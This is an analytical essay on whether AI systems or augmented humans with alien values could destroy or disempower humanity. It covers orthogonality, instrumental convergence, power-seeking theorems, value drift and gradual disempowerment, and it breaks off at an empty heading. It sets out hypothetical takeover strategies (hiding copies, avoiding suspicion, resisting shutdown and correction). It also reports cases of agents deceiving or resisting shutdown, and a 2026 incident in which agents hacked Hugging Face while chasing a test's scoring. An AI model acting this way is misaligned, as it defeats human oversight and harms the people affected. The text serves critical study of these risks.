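# Radically different values in AI and augmented humans as a catastrophic risk

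## What is meant by beings with radically different values

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and humans whose brains or genes have been altered by technology, might one day hold values very different from those of people alive now. Some philosophers and AI researchers consider this a possible cause of global catastrophe, because beings that are more capable than ordinary humans and care about different things could push human civilisation aside or destroy it. Others think the danger is small or manageable, or hope to avoid it by merging humans with machines, and a few would welcome successors of a different kind. Writers use "values", "human" and "catastrophe" in different senses, so their disagreements are hard to follow without fixed definitions.

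### How values can differ

An agent's values are the things it pursues or respects for their own sake, not only as a means to something else. Most people want money as a means, for example, but want their children to be healthy for its own sake. The definition includes "respects" because some values are limits on how an agent acts rather than goals it tries to achieve. A person may refuse to lie, for instance, without trying to maximize honesty in the world.

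The most obvious way for a being's values to differ radically from human values is for it to have different goals. For example, a machine might want as much of the Earth's surface as possible to be perfectly smooth, a goal that includes nothing humans care about. A being may also share every human goal but weigh them differently, which can be just as serious. It might care about health and liberty, as most people do, but be willing to give up all liberty for one more month of average life expectancy. Its list of values would look familiar, but people would have no liberty in the society it built.

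Some minds may be so organised that the word "goal" fits them badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by doing things that further no goal at all. They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, with fresh randomness each time, and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

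Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the scatter among its answers. Variance's share of the total error, called error-incoherence, runs from 0 (the model always makes the same mistake) to 1 (its mistakes have no pattern). A model can improve and still become more incoherent. If its total error falls from 10 units to 4 while the variance falls only from 5 to 3, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

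On exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models' failures varied more when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because among answers to the same question, the longer half varied more but scored about as well. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest ones.

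Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and will less often be the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond these data. The models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, because bias can be defined only relative to a target. A student who answers a hard exam question differently on Monday and Tuesday may have stable values. Even so, anyone who ascribes goals to an AI system should give some evidence that its behaviour is coherent enough for it to have them.

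### Values on reflection

An agent's current desires may not reflect its values, since it may be misinformed or its desires may conflict. Philosophers therefore often ask about its values on reflection, meaning what it would endorse after thinking carefully with knowledge of the relevant facts. In an easy case, a woman campaigns against a dam because she believes it will flood a village. She drops the campaign when she learns that there is no village there, but her values have not changed. A man torn between ambition and his family is a harder case, because he has no factual mistake to correct and might decide differently depending on which considerations he thought about first.

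It is hard to decide which kinds of reflection count. A procedure that includes great gains in knowledge and intelligence may produce a reflective self nearly as foreign as an alien, with ideals that the original person cannot understand. Excluding such gains requires somebody to draw a line, which already depends on a view about which influences enlighten a mind and which corrupt it.

This could become a practical problem for augmented humans (people whose abilities technology has raised beyond the ordinary human range). Suppose an implant makes a woman more intelligent and indifferent to her old friends. She may regard the change as insight, while her earlier self would have regarded it as value drift, a gradual change in values that she would not have endorsed beforehand. Reflection does not settle which view is right, because the two selves would reflect differently.

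Reflection might also lead two beings with different desires today to agree eventually. Whether any slight remaining difference would matter much is a separate question. It depends on value fragility, the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly wrong values would be worth very little by the right ones.

### Human values as the yardstick

Calling a being's values radically different implies a comparison with "human values", which are themselves loosely defined. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that all cultures share a fixed set of basic values, which people rank by importance. Many anthropologists doubt this and find that values get their meaning from particular societies and situations.

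Radical value divergence is therefore best measured against the range of values among humans, not against any single list. It is a difference larger than those among humans, so that one side finds little worth in what the other aims at. A monk and a stockbroker disagree about much, but each can see something in the other's friendships, and both dislike pain. Neither would see any worth in the smooth surfaces that the machine aims to produce. But the human range includes people who saw no worth in the lives of whole nations, so a being could fall within it and still be dangerous.

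The field of AI alignment tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether the field has settled what human values are. They started from four widely cited papers on training AI models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment as a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about its theory of value.

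Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences in place of values. Typically, human raters or other AI models choose the better of two answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the chosen ones. Ninety per cent of the papers treat values as measurable. Some 87% rely on utility maximisation, the idea from economics that an agent's wants fit on a single scale and that it acts to score as high as it can. No particular group of humans whose values the system should follow is named in 91% of the papers.

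Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report around 85% agreement between annotators, but the figures in their own table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable but only 51% of the time on whether it treats them as static or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is not very reliable. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, which is enough to trust the direction of that result but not the exact number. The sample also leans towards preferences because every paper in it cites work on learning from human feedback, and it ends in 2024.

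Even so, preferences are a poor substitute for values. A smoker may prefer to have the next cigarette but value being rid of the habit. When a developer says that a system is aligned with human values, this may only mean that it gives answers some raters liked.

### The kinds of being in question

The debate covers five kinds of being, and two of the terms used for them need defining. A neural interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads from the brain, writes to it, or both. Today's devices are used mainly by patients. An emulated brain is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does.

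| Kind of being | Where its values would come from |
|---|---|
| AI agent (software that plans and acts with some independence) | Human writing, feedback from raters or other AI models, and the aims its developers set |
| Person with a neural interface | Upbringing and culture, as with anyone, plus any effect of the device on mood and motivation |
| Genetically enhanced person | Inherited dispositions, some of them altered, and upbringing |
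| Emulated brain | The original person at the moment of scanning, then later edits and experience as software |
| Human-machine hybrid (a mind that runs partly in a brain and partly in software) | A human life and a machine's training together, with no guarantee that the human part prevails |

The AI agent differs from the other four because it begins with no human values, and the worry is that it will never properly acquire them. The others begin with some human values, which they might lose. Arguments about how training goes wrong therefore mostly don't apply to a person with an implant, and reassurances based on a person's upbringing mostly don't apply to an AI agent. Any of the five might in time become a posthuman, a being that descends from humans, biologically or technically, but is no longer human. The philosopher David Roden has built a theory around the term.

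In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce minds of greater than human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract of the original version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought these minds might be computers alone, but might also be humans enhanced through biology or through interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer together count as one superhuman mind.

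He called the route through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that now covers raising human cognitive ability by implants, genetics, drugs or any other technical means. He thought it was very likely the easier route, because it builds on a brain that already works. He also thought that no government could block either route, because every advance brings such an advantage in business, war and even art that a ban would only give that advantage to someone else.

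Vinge had hoped that augmenting humans would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite" because humans evolved through deadly competition, and that a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder. The best outcome he could hope for was that humans become their own successors. Even then, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once great enough, with the person it had been. Such minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves. An augmented human would then be poorly described as one agent with one set of goals, as a machine may be too. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen even a month or two after the change. But his doubt about growing minds does not depend on his timetable, and it is a reason not to assume that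 a being that starts out human will keep caring about human things.

### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of value

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humans' ability to steer their own societies, whether or not anyone dies. These outcomes can occur together or separately.

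*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford basic necessities in a society that looks rich by economic measures. Taken far enough, this could drive humans extinct without a war or anyone intending it.

The same work also describes a milder scenario of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies now serve people largely because they need people. Labour earns about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI took over the labour, income would no longer go mainly to workers. Humans might still live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they would have no say, and almost all economic activity would go into vast computing projects with no human purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment*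 contrasts this slow process with the abrupt seizure of power in most AI risk scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual accounts, points out that they assume technical progress will continue without interruption. Gradual disempowerment does not require any single AI system with alien goals, because competition between firms and states could be enough to cause it even if each system did as its owner wished.

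In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates loss of value with machines that replace biological minds but have no conscious experience. Such a civilisation could be wealthy and highly capable, but arguably nobody in it would enjoy the wealth. Loss of value can also happen while humans remain in control. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for, and points out that humanity might choose badly.

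We can tell whether a species has died out by counting its members, but deciding whether a surviving civilisation has lost most of its worth requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges. Beings with radically different values would judge differently, so the machines in his example might see nothing wrong with their world.

The same difficulty applies to extinction. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if humans changed themselves into another species, that need not be a catastrophe in his sense. He adds that permanently ruling out every such change might be a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves likewise argues that replacement by enhanced posthumans or AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the intelligence and sentience that make humans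 special. Someone who cares about humans in particular will find that condition too weak. The neutral word for such a replacement is succession, meaning that other beings take over from humans in shaping the future.

Most of the beings in the table are still hypothetical, but AI agents already exist. In January 2026 Hägele and colleagues reported tests in which agents took many steps, using software tools, to fix real programming problems. In the same year Smart and colleagues listed unauthorised actions by agents among the harms that had come with the spread of large AI models.

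## The case that AI with alien values would destroy or displace humanity

The most detailed argument that beings with different values would end human civilisation concerns AI agents. Nick Bostrom developed its philosophical core in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, added an account of where an AI's motives come from in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). All three write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. They worry that it will have goals that have nothing to do with people and will need the resources people are using, but they do not expect it to hate people.

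### Why intelligence does not guarantee human values

A very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise and kind. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that people assume it would be because their experience is of human minds, which are a small cluster among all the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had nearly the same structure. An AI need not care about food, injury or offspring, whereas even an alien from another planet probably would, because it would have evolved as we did.

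Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it has for its own sake, could have "more or less any level of intelligence". By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, though some critics think the wider argument switches between this sense and a richer one. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

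Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent being might not discover what is morally right and want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support this, but Bostrom does not depend on it. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anybody who fully understands them, but an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty such understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way unless it falls on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still pursue his plans with complete competence, and competence makes a system dangerous to anyone in its way.

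The thesis is a claim about which minds are logically possible, not about how likely anyone is to build one with a strange goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans, might be hard in practice. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, likewise stresses the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that a machine could be programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals.

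Bostrom also claims that a machine devoted to computing digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. It is much less obvious for today's models, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and nobody knows how to give them a goal as precise as computing pi. Showing that alien values are likely, and not just possible, therefore takes a separate argument about how developers make these systems.

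### Why training might produce strange motives

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its motives. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, score its outputs, and use a procedure called gradient descent to nudge the numbers in whatever direction improves the score. They repeat this many times. The score depends only on what the system does, so two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same score.

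If developers reward an assistant whenever human raters approve of its answers, it might come to care about helping people. It might instead care about approval, about text that looks like a good answer, or about many small things that English has no words for. Assistants with these different values could all give the same answers in training, but they would behave differently when circumstances changed. For example, an assistant that cared about approval would have a reason to manipulate its raters once it was able to.

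*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on MIRI's website, calls training on behaviour an "incredibly imprecise way to specify goals". The report's online summary, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, says this is because behaviour leaves much about an AI's goals undetermined. More training examples would help, but mainly in situations that resemble the examples. The situation that matters most here is one in which the AI could seize power and get away with it, and developers cannot rehearse that with a real superintelligence.

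All this shows that training could produce strange motives, not that it will. Many curves pass through the same set of points, but a curve-fitting method may reliably pick the smooth one. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) tries to establish the stronger claim by arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. It adds that not knowing which goal we will get is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. That is correct, but the proportion of possible goals that are bad gives the probability of getting a bad one only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them, which critics of such counting arguments deny.

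The argument also assumes that a superintelligence will have goals, in the sense of steering towards an outcome. MIRI argues that it will, because goal-directed behaviour is economically useful, so the leading companies are trying to produce it, and because solving problems over a long period is nearly the same as pursuing a goal. For example, a system that runs a research project for a year has to return to its aim each time a plan fails. This is a persuasive reason to expect the system to pursue a goal during the project, but it does not follow that the system will have any goals afterwards.

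### The comparison with natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known reason for expecting AI to have strange motives comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex rather than people who care above all about leaving descendants. Those desires led our ancestors fairly reliably to calories and children, but people now use contraception and drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which supplies the taste without the calories.

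Robin Hanson's review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, expands on the point about prediction. Knowing that natural selection shaped a mind reveals little about what that mind will want in new surroundings, and ice cream or the peacock's tail would have been very hard to foresee. Similarly, knowing how developers trained an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is far more powerful. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine for a purpose. They guess that today's systems are acquiring shallow impulses a little like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence would pass through such a stage and inherit a disordered set of badly aimed goals.

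The main objection is that training differs from evolution in important ways. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens training to breeding instead. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch how each dog behaves, choose which ones reproduce and change the criteria when something goes wrong, whereas natural selection has no supervisor. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because breeders who chose dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

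A deeper difference between evolution and AI training is what each adjusts. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process, and each person then learned for one lifetime and died. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humanity's sudden rise in ability came when these short-lived learners found ways to pass on what they knew. AI developers already keep and improve a single large model, so on this view nobody should expect the same sudden leap from AI. If the right comparison for AI training is a person's lifetime of learning rather than the history of the species, then human desires also follow their training signal quite closely. A child, for example, comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding.

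The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that evolution could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before developers begin to shape its conduct, so by then it probably understands "honesty" and "helpfulness". Although a model can understand a concept without caring about it, Carlsmith argues that training can more easily build a motive around a concept the model already has.

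Some critics want to drop the analogy with evolution altogether. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution has no goals for humans to have strayed from, and that researchers can now directly observe how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. It argues that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than evidence from the history of a different process. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain that the whole book offers vague theory and long parables instead of evidence.

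Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the details do not need to match. They write that the squirrel-like drives are one example of how things could go wrong, and that any method of growing a superintelligence, including one with no parallel in biology, is likely to run into some kind of complication. This reply preserves their conclusion but gives up much of the support that the analogy was supposed to provide. Human evolution proves that a powerful selection process can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for. But one case from biology cannot establish how often this happens under gradient descent or how far the resulting motives stray, which are questions that experiments on trained models can at least begin to answer.

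### Why different goals call for the same means

A strange goal, such as computing digits of pi, is not dangerous in itself. Bostrom uses a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why a superintelligent machine with that goal probably would not just sit in a basement and compute. Some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving, where motorists have different destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel.

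Bostrom discusses five such means. An agent that no longer exists usually cannot advance its goal, so even a machine that does not fear death has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to keep its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would stop working for them. That reason would apply whether the change to its goals was an accident or a correction by its developers. The other three means are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

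Each of these has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it enough to make deals, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for their own sake. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence. If rivals of similar power have already taken everything within reach, there may be nothing left to gather. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions therefore concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. It could use the matter of other solar systems for computers and defences even if it cared only about one planet. Even a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that nothing else it valued suffered.

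Humans matter to such an agent because they might switch it off and because their bodies, land and power stations are made of useful material. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who have built one superintelligence might build a competitor, so the first would have limited time to act. They expect it to avoid suspicion, hide copies of itself, and build its own factories through hired people who do not know of one another. They think it would remove humans' ability to interfere only once it no longer needed them. Bostrom warns against trusting an AI on the basis of its past cooperation. If it cooperates as a means to its goal, it will stop when something else works better.

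A small example shows how a preference for survival can arise without any desire to survive. An agent must choose between two branches. One leads to a single outcome, in which the agent shuts down for good. The other leads to three outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent can pick whichever it likes. Suppose that its preferences are random, so that all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely. Each outcome comes first in 6 of the 24. Shutdown is therefore the favourite in 6 rankings, and A, B or C is the favourite in 18. The chance that the best outcome lies in the larger branch is

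18/24 = 3/4

With n outcomes in the larger branch, the chance is n/(n + 1), so 99 outcomes would raise it to 99%. The agent stays on because its favourite outcome usually requires it to, not because it values survival or choice for their own sake.

This result depends on the assumption of randomness. If designers could ensure that nine in ten agents ranked shutdown first, only one in ten would take the larger branch, however many outcomes it contained.

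### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, for agents that move through many situations over time. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad restates their theorems and argues that people have drawn stronger conclusions from them than they support.

In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and every step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. The power of a state s measures how well the agent can expect to do from there on:

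Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in s. R(s) is the reward of s, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the rewards the states might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state, so its power is the average of one such number, which is 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two other states and stay there will choose the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent has more power under the definition.

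Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as another under most ways of assigning rewards, if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other state's futures. "Most" means that, for any beliefs about the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling which state receives which reward favour the state with more options as favour the other. They also proved that, when an agent can move to either of two regions and has no other way into them, moving to the one with more options tends to be the best plan. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, so the best plan usually avoids it. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

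Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's thesis claims both that some means would help with many goals and that agents will pursue those means. But agents have several goals at once, and a means that helps with some may conflict with others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and the theorems do not imply this. They are even consistent with an agent that shuts itself down because it likes that outcome best.

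Thorstad also objects that shuffling rewards ignores the people who choose them. Someone who meets an old woman could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most reshufflings of the moral value of these acts would make one of the other acts better than helping. But nobody concludes from this that a moderately decent person will probably attack her. An AI might lack even moderate decency, but showing this would take an argument about AI beyond the number of bad options.

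His cleverest example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most agents would enter it. In the small example above, if 100 harmless outcomes replaced shutdown, the agent's favourite outcome would be among them with probability 100/103, or about 97%. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. If the defender instead accepts the result, developers have an easy way to make most agents harmless.

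An earlier model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2015) divides the universe into regions. Its agent takes a region's resources when it would gain more by using them elsewhere than it could possibly lose in that region. If the state of the human region can change the agent's utility by at most 5 units, and the region's resources would add 8 units elsewhere, the agent takes them. Thorstad answers that the weight on the human region is set outside the model, presumably by designers, who would have every reason to make it large, and that the agent would then bring resources to the humans.

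Thorstad is less convincing when he complains that such models treat AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp why it should not. Bostrom distinguished competence from moral motivation to address this case. Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that a very capable AI would lack moral motivation, but its capability alone does not show that it would have any.

So the theorems do not show that AI is likely to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they do not rely on randomly chosen goals. They argue separately that developers cannot instil the goals they want, though they allow that a superintelligence that cared deeply about humans is possible. Thorstad agrees that agents who care nothing for humanity would not treat it well. Instrumental convergence explains why indifference would be dangerous in a very powerful agent, but it is harder to determine whether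 training will produce indifference.

### The argument in numbered steps

Carlsmith reduces the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to three premises and a conclusion. His third premise combines a claim about what a superintelligence would try to do with a claim about whether it could succeed. The two claims need different evidence, so the version below separates them.

1. AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange motives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training.
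2. What such a system would want most is a world that humans would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligence with these motives would try to take control of the world and reshape it accordingly.
4. It would succeed.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with such methods, the result will be a world that humans would find almost worthless.

Doubts about when superintelligence will arrive do not touch this conclusion, which is conditional on somebody building it.

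Tests of existing AI systems have so far given mixed evidence on premise 1. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can understand, though Carlsmith cautions that such findings are subject to strong selection effects. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but mostly for recognisable ends such as finishing a task or remaining helpful. Carlsmith had yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien long-term goal. But he finds some models' recorded reasoning creepy and thinks it quite plausible that their underlying motives are strange. He also complains that worried observers learn from bad incidents but not from the many occasions when models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

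Premise 2 depends on value fragility, and experiments on present systems can provide little evidence about a world that a superintelligence has rebuilt. Carlsmith accepts the premise for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he thinks developers can instead aim for AI that safely follows instructions, which would not need such exact values.

More recent evidence for premise 3 comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later noted that they had also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure,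 on the grounds that it might be generally useful. This is instrumental convergence in a real system, although the goal it served, doing well on a test, was hardly alien. Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more scattered over longer tasks counts against the premise, since taking over the world would require steady pursuit of one aim.

There is less evidence on premise 4, because no AI tested so far is a superintelligence in the sense the argument requires. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can cooperate to get past real defences, but not that they could withstand governments and companies determined to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. Rising scores on tests of hacking and long-term planning are also relevant, but a successful takeover would require more than the abilities these tests measure.

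MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. If that figure rested on this argument alone, the four premises would need an average probability of about 97%, each judged assuming the earlier ones are true. That is hard to justify for premise 1 in particular, because its main support is an analogy and some early experiments with mixed results. At 90% each, the conclusion would have a probability of about 66%, which would still be a terrible risk.

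## The case that augmented humans could become the threat

Augmented humans start out with human values, so any danger from them would not come from faulty training. Writers have suggested four other sources: enhancement may change what a person cares about, competition may favour beings that care about fewer things, enhanced and ordinary people may come into conflict, and a state may use the technology to control what its subjects want. The last two could cause a catastrophe even if the people responsible had values well within the human range.

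### Value drift in an amplified mind

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes online as tsvibt, wants to help create many people of extraordinary intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he wrote that he expects human intelligence amplification (HIA) to lower the risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he listed every reason he could think of for the opposite view. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some give him pause. Most concern whether amplified people would speed up dangerous AI research, but several also explain how their values might change.

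He has in mind a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He counts wisdom and good judgement as parts of intelligence in principle, but people can easily raise only what they can measure, which in practice means IQ. He compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but otherwise the change would be disastrous.

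An amplified person's values could shift in several ways. The technique might alter their interests directly, for example by strengthening some kinds of thinking more than others. People who know they have been amplified might see themselves differently and choose different causes and friends. Parents and teachers might also find it harder to pass on values, because they rely on argument, friendship and punishment, which they have used only on ordinary children. A girl who sees flaws in every argument her teachers give for honesty may find a better one or decide that none exists. If other people persecute her for being different, she may become selfish or nihilistic.

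How far values drift probably depends on the method of augmentation. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates the danger much higher for brain emulation than for other methods. Engineers would copy as much of a brain as they could and fill the gaps with whatever worked. He expects the structures beneath the cortex, which he thinks matter most for values, to be especially hard to model. The emulation might therefore reason like the original person but want different things. Implants and gene editing carry less of this risk because implants modify a working human brain and gene editing modifies the natural process that grows one.

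Even so, a strong push on one trait can move others. Benson-Tilsen estimates how strong the push could be if scientists assembled a genome with many variants linked to high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. He rounds this down to one ninth, whose square root, one third, is the correlation between score and IQ. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score would then give

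10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations ≈ 50 IQ points

The same arithmetic applies to traits that nobody intended to change. If the score correlated at only 0.1 with indifference to other people's feelings, this genome would raise indifference by 10 × 0.1 = 1 standard deviation. Both calculations assume that patterns among people alive today continue far outside the present range, an assumption nobody has tested. Scientists could select against an unwanted shift, but only in a trait they had thought to measure.

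Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic doubt in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The parts of the brain evolved to work together within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. He therefore asked whether a human made much more intelligent would stay sane. Benson-Tilsen makes a related point, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change that raises intelligence but did not, the change probably harms survival or reproduction in some way. That harm might not matter today, for example if the brain just needs more food. Insanity is also a different problem from value drift, and a highly intelligent person who stays sane but stops caring about other people could be more dangerous than one who goes insane.

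"Value drift" is also an awkward term for a genetically enhanced child, who has no earlier self to object to the change. The child's values have to be compared with those of the parents, or with those of the child they would otherwise have had.

One amplified person whose values drift is unlikely to threaten civilisation. For that to happen, many amplified people would have to drift in the same direction and gain a great deal of power. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first large group might form a close community, share the same mistakes and stop correcting one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. This is plausible, but it could also describe many existing elites. It is a reason to expect amplified people to make bad decisions, but much weaker evidence that they would come to place no value on what other humans want.

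### Competition that removes what people value

A population's values can change even if no individual's do, if members with certain values multiply faster than the rest. Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Biological evolution is slow, but an emulated brain could copy itself as fast as it could obtain hardware, and the copies could redesign themselves.

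1. Once minds can copy and redesign themselves, those that put everything into growth will multiply faster than the rest.
2. Much of what makes life worth living, such as play, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness itself, uses time and resources.
3. These things may have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might not help minds of a new kind.
4. So if nothing restrains the competition, minds that keep them will end up with a vanishing share of the world's resources.

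Bostrom describes two ways in which step 3 might come true. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. A mind doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can hire a module that does it better. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with one another, none of them conscious. In the other scenario, consciousness survives because it is useful, but conscious minds do nothing except repetitive work. Humour and dancing may once have shown possible mates and allies that a person had wit and energy to spare. Minds that could inspect each other directly would not need such displays.

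Over a long enough period, a small disadvantage in growth can leave a group with a tiny share of total wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends enough on leisure to grow by only 4.5%. The first group is twice as rich after about 145 years, and after about 960 years the second holds only 1% of the total. The second group is by then far richer than when it began, so a small share need not mean poverty. A small share becomes fatal if growth reaches a limit and both groups want the same land and energy, or if the richer group stops respecting the other's property.

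Bostrom's proposed remedy is to control evolution by changing which traits give an advantage. A government could tax minds that had discarded what makes life worthwhile and subsidise those that had kept it. But a country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that did not. He therefore argues that the remedy may require a "singleton", a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its control. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

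This remedy is drastic, and the danger it addresses depends on a guess about minds nobody has built. The guess could be wrong, since play might turn out to be essential to learning, and consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable intelligence. The argument about competition is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment applies the same argument to AI systems instead of altered humans.

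### A split between enhanced and ordinary people

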